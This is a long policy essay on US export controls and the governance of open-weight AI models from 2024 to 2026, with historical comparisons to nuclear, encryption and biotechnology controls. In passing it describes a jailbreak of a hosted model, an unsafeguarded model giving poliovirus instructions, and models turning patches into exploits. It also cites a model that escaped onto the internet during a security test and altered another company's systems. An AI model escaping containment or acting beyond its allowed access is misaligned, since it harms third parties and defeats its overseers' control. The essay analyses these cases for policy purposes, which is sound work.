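Biden's order limited the question to large models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied it, received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report's chapter *Policy Approaches* compares three options.

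The government could restrict publication by banning it for some models, requiring export licences, or making developers widen access in stages. This might make it harder for someone to get help with a biological weapon, and for rival countries to build on American models. But it would also hamper research, including safety research, and investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing, the risk would remain. A rule that covered only large models would also miss some harms, such as sexual images of children, which people already make with image models too small to meet the order's definition.

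Alternatively, the government could monitor the models and prepare to act. That would give it time to hire experts and aim any restriction at a specific danger, at some cost to taxpayers and to the companies that had to supply information. The last option was to leave developers alone or promote open models, for example through subsidies and government purchasing. NTIA thought this would burden developers least but leave officials poorly placed to notice or respond to a danger.

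In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) chose to monitor the risks of open model weights rather than restrict their release. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It also argued that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to assess that risk.

### Monitoring, and what became of it

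Waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can withdraw a published model. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter therefore proposed testing closed models, which usually acquire new abilities before open-weight models do. NTIA called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway". Restrictions are most effective during this interval, because an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once an open-weight model that has it is released.

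For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. For cyberattacks, the sign might be how far a closed model gets through a simulated company network, and the response might be a temporary ban on publishing models that can complete the attack. NTIA wanted restrictions only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also wanted officials to consider measures other than restricting models, such as controls on the physical materials for a weapon.

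NTIA warned against using size to decide which models deserved attention. Biden's order referred to models with tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration kept parts of NTIA's approach. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and CAISI, the successor to the government's AI Safety Institute, has tested several Chinese ones. It is less clear whether anyone has set thresholds that would trigger a response. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the administration has a framework for reviewing advanced models but had not published it by October 2026.

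Preparation matters more now than it did in 2024, because the estimated time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models in cyber capability has fallen to four to seven months. The Commerce Department spent about a year studying its next measure, an export rule, and then gave companies 120 days to comply. If work on a rule began when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability and went at that pace, open-weight models would catch up before the rule arrived.

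### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it would also have required a company to get a licence before sending a closed model's weights abroad if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

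BIS treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of the model's ability. It left out models below a computing threshold because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make serious misuse much easier.

BIS would normally have refused licences to export the weights to most countries. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories could have received the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. They could also have stored the weights in most other countries, though not in China. The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. But BIS placed no new limits on foreigners' use of American models through websites or other hosted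 services. It wanted to control where the weights went because a thief who copied them would permanently have the model's full abilities.

BIS exempted published weights, using the definition of "published" in its existing regulations. Officials had denied the same exclusion to encryption software in 1996. BIS cited NTIA's report and added that no open-weight model was known to exceed 10²⁶ operations, that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that small companies had used open weights to build useful products, such as translation programs. It judged that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

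### A licence for one customer, none for everyone

Under the rule, an American company that had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to give a copy to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would probably have refused it. If the company had posted the same file on Hugging Face, it would have needed no licence, and anyone, including the bank and the Chinese army, could have downloaded it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its name from this gap.

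The exemption was reasonable for the open-weight models that existed in January 2025, which were all thought to be below the threshold. But it had no upper limit, so it would also have covered the first published model above the threshold, however dangerous. BIS promised to keep watching and could have amended the rule, but an amendment after publication would have come too late for that model.

Few companies would have published a model just to avoid a licence, because that would have meant giving away a very expensive product. The exemption mattered more for companies that had other reasons to publish, such as selling the chips or computing services that people need to run a model. For them, the rule removed a legal obstacle to publication, the step that made a release irreversible.

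BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model from the licence requirement. The exemption follows from the idea of marginal risk, since nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is freely available. One company could therefore free others from the rule by publishing a more capable model's weights, and foreign developers could decide how much of the American control remained. If a Chinese developer had published a model as capable as one that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, American companies could have exported, without a licence, closed weights trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

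The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule, so none of these effects had time to appear. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce the rule and that a formal notice and a replacement were to follow. The department therefore had no working export category for model weights when it decided to act against a particular company a year later.

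### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as closed models in June 2026. Fable 5 had safeguards intended to prevent its use in cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak (a way around such safeguards), and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken those concerns seriously.

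On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The company faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Newstimes, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

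The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said officials had given only an oral description of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge. But comparing the model with others was the right way to assess marginal risk, and Lutnick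 did not address that comparison in his letter.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions, writing that Anthropic had made significant progress and had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter.

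Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how a second company, also on 26 June, limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation on advanced models, but after the letter to Anthropic ten days later, a company had to consider what might happen if it declined.

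### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The department had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

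He cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because most of the people who lost access had no connection with those countries.

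A more basic question was whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of technology. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is generally not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked that power.

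The government could reply that a foreign company can learn a great deal from a hosted model through distillation, or training another model on its answers. That concern is real, but the regulations already allow a similar risk with software. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

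The government's legal position was therefore weakest for the access it restricted, which was to hosted models. The weights themselves probably count as technology, so sending them to a foreign company would have been a much clearer export. But Anthropic had not published the weights, and the dispute was about what people could do with the models it hosted.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The restrictions ended a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. Members of Congress had also sent the department questions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

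### What the government could switch off

Anthropic took two models offline within hours of the directive because it ran them on machines it controlled. If the company had published the weights on 11 June, the same directive could have stopped it from offering a hosted service, but people who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them. Lutnick also could not have restricted access to a list of trusted partners once the weights were public.

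Because the decision could be reversed, it also limited the harm from a possible mistake. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, customers lost two useful models for less than three weeks. But because a hosted model is easy to switch off, officials may have been more willing to act on thin evidence. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

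The shutdown also gave customers abroad a reason to prefer open weights. On 13 June Z.ai published GLM-5.2, advertising that any business could run it on its own hardware regardless of borders. Lawfare called this the market's reply. Z.ai had almost certainly begun preparing the release before the shutdown, and the model was less capable than the best American ones, but the timing helped its sales pitch. A Canadian business that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service because of a letter to a company in California, whereas no such letter could have disabled a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

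### The dispute over Chinese open weights

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned attention from American closed models to Chinese open ones. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Some officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also considered sanctions against Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models.

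Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. They argued that open models make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

OpenAI's position changed quickly. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) grouped OpenAI with Anthropic. It also reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, saw a risk of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that mainly protect large companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had both signed the letter by 27 July, leaving Anthropic as the best-known company that had not.

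That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and keep it for its own army and police.

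Amodei proposed that the United States take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disagreed with the industry letter about defenders. In biology, he thought, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

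These measures would also help Anthropic, since two of them would slow its Chinese competitors. But the argument against a ban on business use goes against the company's commercial interest, as Amodei pointed out, and it is convincing because ransomware gangs would ignore a ban that banks would obey. The case for testing does not depend on Anthropic's motives either, since CAISI and its British counterpart had just shown with Kimi K3 that government testers could publish useful results before a developer released its weights.

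Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, examines what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Feasibility depends on what the ban covers. The government could fairly easily stop its contractors from using certain models, because it can check their work and cancel their contracts. It could also order American hosting companies to stop offering a model. Stopping individuals from running a copy at home would require searching their computers, and no American law could stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

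The Republican chairs of two House committees recommended measures mainly from the easier end of that range. In their report of 20 November 2026, according to The Record, they called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight alternatives. They warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. The recommended measures would reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and the danger of hidden flaws in important systems, but would do little about attackers who use the same weights, which was the danger that NTIA and BIS had mostly considered.

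### A safety review without open models

The administration's voluntary review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the omission partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The review's framework is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm exactly what it covers.

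If the exclusion is real, the odd incentive of January 2025 has returned in another form. A company faces a government review if it keeps its model on its own servers, where it can fix or withdraw it, but not if it plans to publish the weights and lose that control. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less thoroughly.

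Opponents reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but a closed model's developer can respond when this happens, so the comparison is weak. A better answer is to test copies with the safeguards removed. If such a copy adds little to what criminals can already do, the missing safeguards matter less. If it adds a lot, that is the most important fact for officials to know about the release.

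Such a test needs to be demanding. MacCarthy mentions that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This confirms that the refusals were gone, but not that the instructions were correct or more useful than what a determined person could find elsewhere.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He accepts that some people would still get them, but points out that most users rely on Hugging Face or on cloud companies such as Amazon, which are subject to American law. NTIA had similarly suggested in 2024 that the government could require such platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. This would make a dangerous model harder to find and more expensive to run, and might deter casual misuse. It would do much less to hinder a skilled attacker who had already downloaded the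 model or knew where to find another copy.

MacCarthy would let foreign developers sell in the United States only if they passed the review. That could influence companies that earn money from American users. Moonshot, for example, could lose revenue from large American companies that host Kimi K3. The requirement would have little influence on a developer that publishes for prestige or because its government wants it to.

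### China has not settled its policy either

American arguments often assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Xi put openness first among four principles, but the second was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. China's main regulation on generative AI also gives development and security equal emphasis and does not settle what happens when they conflict.

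The Chinese government also has reasons to worry about open-weight models. Anyone who can use Kimi K3 against an American company can use it against a Chinese one, and people can retrain an open-weight model to produce content that China censors. If China restricted its developers, open-weight models would improve more slowly and an American restriction on publishing weights would have more effect, although the models already published would remain in use.

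The American and Chinese governments could discuss this uncertainty. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm China too. MacCarthy hoped that talks on AI safety, due to begin in September 2026, could start with similarly narrow common interests. Both recognise that American testing alone cannot cover the models that most worry American officials.

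### Where export controls can still act

Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute worked on export controls and sanctions as a State Department lawyer. He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks at the right chokepoints. The measures that officials and companies have tried or proposed since 2024 suggest where those chokepoints might be.

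One option is to control the weights file before it is published. The January 2025 rule would have controlled the transfer of closed weights, and a future rule could also cover publication if officials withheld the exclusion for published material, as they once did for encryption. Such a rule would work best on American developers, whom the government can punish, and would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds. Mayer Brown notes that BIS already has a temporary category for emerging technologies. BIS could use it to announce which technical features concern it, so that every developer would know the rule before receiving a letter.

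The government can also control access to computing power. Export controls on chips reach Chinese developers who would ignore an American rule on publication, but the controls act slowly and smugglers evade them. They also affect every model a company trains, whether safe or dangerous. In January 2025, BIS warned American cloud companies to be careful when training a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of a foreign company, because the customer might send the weights abroad. A cloud company can see who is paying for a very large training run, but one more download of a published file would be hard to notice.

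Hosted models are a third possible chokepoint, because developers use them for distillation. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. American developers can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, and the government could sanction the companies responsible. The June directive was a poor example of how to restrict access, because it cut off every customer to reach a few and relied on a law that may not cover hosted models.

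The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, has proposed a safe harbour. A safe harbour protects a company from legal penalties if it meets conditions the government sets in advance. For open weights, those conditions might include outside testing of altered copies and a waiting period before publication. A developer would then know what it had to do, which Anthropic did not know before 12 June. A small company could publish a harmless model without hiring lawyers to guess how officials might react.

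A safe harbour would resemble the FCC's registration of telephones, except that officials could not undo a mistaken approval. The developer would also keep its legal protection if the tests missed a dangerous ability. A safe harbour would therefore suit models well below the level of known danger better than frontier models, for which testers are least sure what to look for.

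## Which features decided the outcomes, and which of them model weights share

Publishing a model's weights changes most of the answers to the five questions, so the table has two rows for weights, one for before publication and one for after. These rows also cover the seventh case, US policy from 2024 to 2026.

| Case | Object of control | How easily others could copy it | Could anyone reverse a release? | Did experts agree on the harm? | Later control point | Result |
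|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy, 1939–1979 | Knowledge | Ideas easily; weapons only with an industry | No | Not in 1939; more so by mid-1940 | Uranium and plutonium | Delays of up to about two years |
| Nuclear inspection, from 1957 | Materials | With great difficulty | Partly: suppliers could stop deliveries | Largely | Enrichment and reprocessing equipment | About ten nuclear states; Kennedy had feared up to 25 |
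| Encryption exports, to 2000 | Software | Within minutes | No | No | None | Restrained companies for years; failed against free programs |
| Telephone attachments, 1956–1977 | Connections to a network | Fairly easily | Yes: unplug the device | Eventually, on specific hazards | Disconnection | Technical standards replaced a ban |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1982 | Experiments | Only with a laboratory and training | Yes, unless an organism escaped | On caution, not on the size of the risk | Laboratories and grants | The pause held; the feared hazards did not appear |
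| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Details of experiments | Only by skilled virologists | No | No: 12 votes to 6 | Laboratories and DNA orders | Journals published both papers |
| Weights before publication | A file on guarded machines | A rival needs months and a large budget; a thief needs hours | Yes: close the hosted service | No | Publication itself; chips and cloud services | Two hosted models went offline within hours in June 2026 |
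| Weights after publication | A file that anyone may hold | Within hours | No | No | Only for some kinds of misuse | Nobody can recall the copies |

### What separated success from failure

The outcomes depended most on whether there was a later control point. Khan's centrifuge drawings and Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, crossed borders equally easily. But Libya could not enrich uranium with drawings alone, while anyone who received PGP could use it at once.

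Officials could learn more from decisions they could reverse. The FCC and NIH could relax their rules as evidence arrived, because they could tighten them again. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers could not recall them once they were published. Some irreversible releases, such as that of strong encryption, did not end badly, but nobody could have undone them if they had.

Agreement among experts mattered less than the success of the DNA pause might suggest. Biologists in 1974 disagreed about the size of the danger, but their community was so small that agreeing on a short pause was enough. American physicists similarly agreed to withhold fission papers in 1940, though only within the United States.

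The outcomes depended on more than ease of copying. A commercial browser was as easy to copy as PGP, but export controls worked only on the browser, because its maker had to obey the law. Unpublished weights resemble the browser, since a few identifiable companies hold them, but once published they are closer to PGP.

### Vermeer's comparison

Vermeer compared a partly different set of technologies for RAND in 2024: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer scored each on whether it had security or safety risks, dual uses, high barriers to development, and physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology has all four. Encryption has risks and dual uses, but neither high barriers nor controllable assets. The Internet was dual-use and ran on controllable equipment, but it posed no obvious danger at first and the barriers to entry fell over time.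 Genetic engineering had risks and controllable assets, such as cell cultures, but low barriers. Vermeer also scored it as not dual-use, noting that this describes policy at the time of Asilomar. That score would be hard to defend for biology today, after the H5N1 dispute.

Vermeer's advice depends on how AI develops. Something like the IAEA might work if AI poses serious risks that governments agree on, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that authorities can monitor. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies that set standards by consensus, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption and advises governments to look instead to genetic engineering, where trusted organisations such as the National Academies helped researchers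 agree on rules.

Open-weight models in 2026 meet some of the conditions for the nuclear approach and some of those for genetic engineering. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 are good evidence of a serious cyber risk, but the evidence on mass-casualty weapons is much weaker. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and thousands of chips, while acquiring an open-weight one takes only a download. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device. Authorities can find a large training cluster but cannot monitor every personal device that could run a model.

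A single score for barriers to development suits nuclear weapons, because each new country has to build its own industry, but not model weights, which everyone else can copy once one developer has paid for the training. The nuclear advice therefore fits developers before publication, except that agreement on the risk is missing. Once the weights are public, the people who might misuse them face barriers as low as those in Vermeer's last scenario.

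Vermeer's own evidence is a reason for caution about copying the governance of genetic engineering. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from embryos with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese regulations and after researchers had publicly called for a moratorium. Other scientists had known about the work but did not stop it. Compared with 1974, the research community was larger, more money was at stake, and the disputes involved ethics as well as safety. At least the first two problems, a larger community and more money, also apply to AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a call to pause giant AI experiments, which many of the signatories ignored.

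The disagreement over open weights may be narrower than it looks. Buytaert (2026) reports in *Responsibility follows control* that more than 230 companies and organisations signed the industry letter defending them. Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, supports open weights but would accept blocking a release that made mass-casualty harm much easier. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wants mandatory tests but does not object to publishing harmless models. The two mostly disagree about when a risk is large enough, and well enough established, to justify stopping a release. The biologists at Asilomar had a similar disagreement and still assigned experiments to laboratories.

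Vermeer also advises policymakers to be wary of any system that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. This advice is sound for published weights but seems too pessimistic for unpublished ones, given how long export controls restrained companies that sold encryption.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing something dangerous can make people safer. Computer security researchers publish software flaws for this reason, usually after giving the maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this works. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which critics of OpenAI's caution used arguments borrowed from computer security.

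How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A criminal group with some technical skill but no money to train a model gains a great deal from someone else's weights, while a government with its own advanced AI laboratory gains little. The zone has probably widened since 2020, because users need less skill when a model can plan and carry out an attack.

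Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the danger, if an effective defence exists, and if they can distribute it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw without help.

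In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the weakness in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Publishing centrifuge designs in the 1960s would have been worse still, because the designs would not have helped anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

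Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI can imitate people, which lets attackers exploit social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and companies could not easily stop staff from identifying callers by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe did not count the benefits of publication other than security, such as economic growth, which might still outweigh the harm.

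By 2026 much of the concern was about attacks on software, where Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure worked best. Capable models do help defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). But a software maker learns exactly what to fix from a report of a flaw, whereas defenders who download a model still have to search their software for flaws before attackers do.

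A patch can also help attackers. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, they can work out what was fixed and then attack people who have not updated. Partly because some users update slowly, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after a fix (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Comparing versions in this way used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has since turned Firefox fixes into exploits too. Capable open weights are therefore more dangerous for organisations that take months to install patches than for those that can install them within hours.

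Biological threats fit the software model badly because vaccines can take much longer to develop than patches. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of research. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, yet Britain authorised the first fully tested one almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited longer for doses. If a published AI model substantially helped people make a dangerous virus, attackers could benefit long before defenders had a remedy.

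Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else soon will. If everyone relies on it, everyone publishes. They want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make. That works for a profession that can act together, as the biologists did in 1974, but a government that can bind only its own developers also has to consider what foreign developers will do.

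### How much time a delay buys

Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill at cyberattacks, and defenders with access to it need nine months to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. The nine months is purely illustrative. By AISI's estimate from July 2026, an open-weight model with similar abilities follows four to seven months after the closed one. Attackers then have two to five months in which to use it before the defenders finish:

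exposure = time needed for defence − (lag + added delay)

If the result is negative, there is no exposure. A rule that made developers wait six more months would delay publication until ten to thirteen months after the closed model, by which time the defenders would have finished.

The rule closes the gap only if every capable developer follows it, because attackers need just one model. For example, one developer might be four months behind the closed model and another seven. If only the slower developer waits, the faster one publishes after four months and the exposure remains five months. If only the faster one waits, the slower one publishes after seven months and the exposure falls to two.

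Partial compliance therefore helps only if it includes the leading open-weight developers, most of whom are Chinese. Buytaert would require clear evidence that blocking a release would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country. An American restriction would usually fail that test if Chinese developers were about to publish something similar, but it could pass if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of theirs.

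In August 2026, Z.ai announced a voluntary two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it tested and strengthened safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. In the example above, a two-week delay would remove between a tenth and a quarter of the exposure. Z.ai also published the weights of a 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

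It is unclear whether Chinese developers would wait six months. According to Webster, observers have speculated since January 2025 that the Chinese government would eventually force its companies to keep their models closed, but the companies have continued to release open models.

The exposure also depends on the estimated lag. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for cyber capability would leave two to three months of exposure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of various abilities, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. If the private figure also applied to cyberattacks, the exposure would be a month at most.

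How long defenders need matters even more. If they needed two years, as they might for a vaccine, a six-month delay would reduce the exposure from 17–20 months to 11–14. A short delay is therefore much more useful against software attacks than against biological ones.

Defenders also have to use the time that a delay gives them. The personal blog post *a year to fix security* credits two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, with using closed models to help companies, governments and nonprofits fix flaws before open-weight models acquired the same abilities. But delaying open weights can also deprive defenders of tools. Axios reports that during a break-in at Hugging Face, the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only after safeguards on American models had prevented them from helping.

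### Control points that remain after publication

Authorities cannot use nuclear-style accounting to count the copies of a published model, but they can still act on some of what a person needs to find the model, run it or use its output to cause harm.

#### Chips and cloud services

Running a model takes computing power, but a single attack may need very little. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated company network, using 100 million tokens (word fragments), costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but at its price $1,000 would pay for about 840 attempts, and a cloud company would have no reason to notice a bill of that size.

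Limits on chips and cloud accounts can hinder large-scale misuse, but they can't hinder someone running a smaller model at home. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls to protect privacy. They suggest that controls on computing power may affect when people gain an ability and who gains it first, more than whether it spreads.

#### Hosting sites

Removing a model from platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub mainly hinders casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removal a significant barrier to such misuse.

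Enforcement would also be difficult on the platforms that host models. Özcan and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, many of them altered versions of others. A platform could automatically block exact copies of a banned file, but changing a single weight produces a file that no longer matches. Removing a flawed model also does not fix the products that other companies have already built on it.

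#### DNA suppliers

Screening DNA orders is the only one of these measures that does not require knowing which model a person used or where it ran, so it can obstruct someone who used a model offline on a private computer. It cannot affect cyberattacks or fraud, and it would miss a person who already had a dangerous pathogen.

#### Liability

Courts can order companies to pay for harm they could have prevented. Buytaert wants each party to be responsible for what it controls. A developer controls testing and the decision to publish, while a company that builds a product on the model controls which data the model can reach and which of its actions need human approval. Someone who deliberately misuses the model is responsible for that choice. Buytaert compares this with drink-driving. Many American states hold the driver responsible but also let victims sue a bar that served the driver when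 he was visibly drunk. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that cloud companies could be partly liable if they made too little effort to stop misuse.

Liability works best against careless businesses that have money and a known address. If a company let an AI agent delete a customer's records without approval, the customer could sue the company whether the model was open or closed. A ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service would ignore the threat of a lawsuit, and no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

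Liability could also give developers a reason to test altered copies of a model before publishing it, if they expected to pay for foreseeable misuse. It would influence Chinese developers mainly in countries where they had customers or assets that a court could reach.

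## Arguments for and against reasoning from these cases

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, recounts this in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* and warns against expecting too much from such comparisons. Other critics say AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to be useful.

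### Forty-three works on nuclear history

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "IAEA" or "arms control". She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance, discussed a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. She found more works in their reference lists.

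The works address four problems. Some study the uncertain early years, from the discovery of fission to the Baruch Plan. Others deal with military strategy, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety rules like those for nuclear power stations. Publishing model weights is not one of the four problems, and Hatz repeats Sastry and colleagues' view that it has no direct nuclear parallel.

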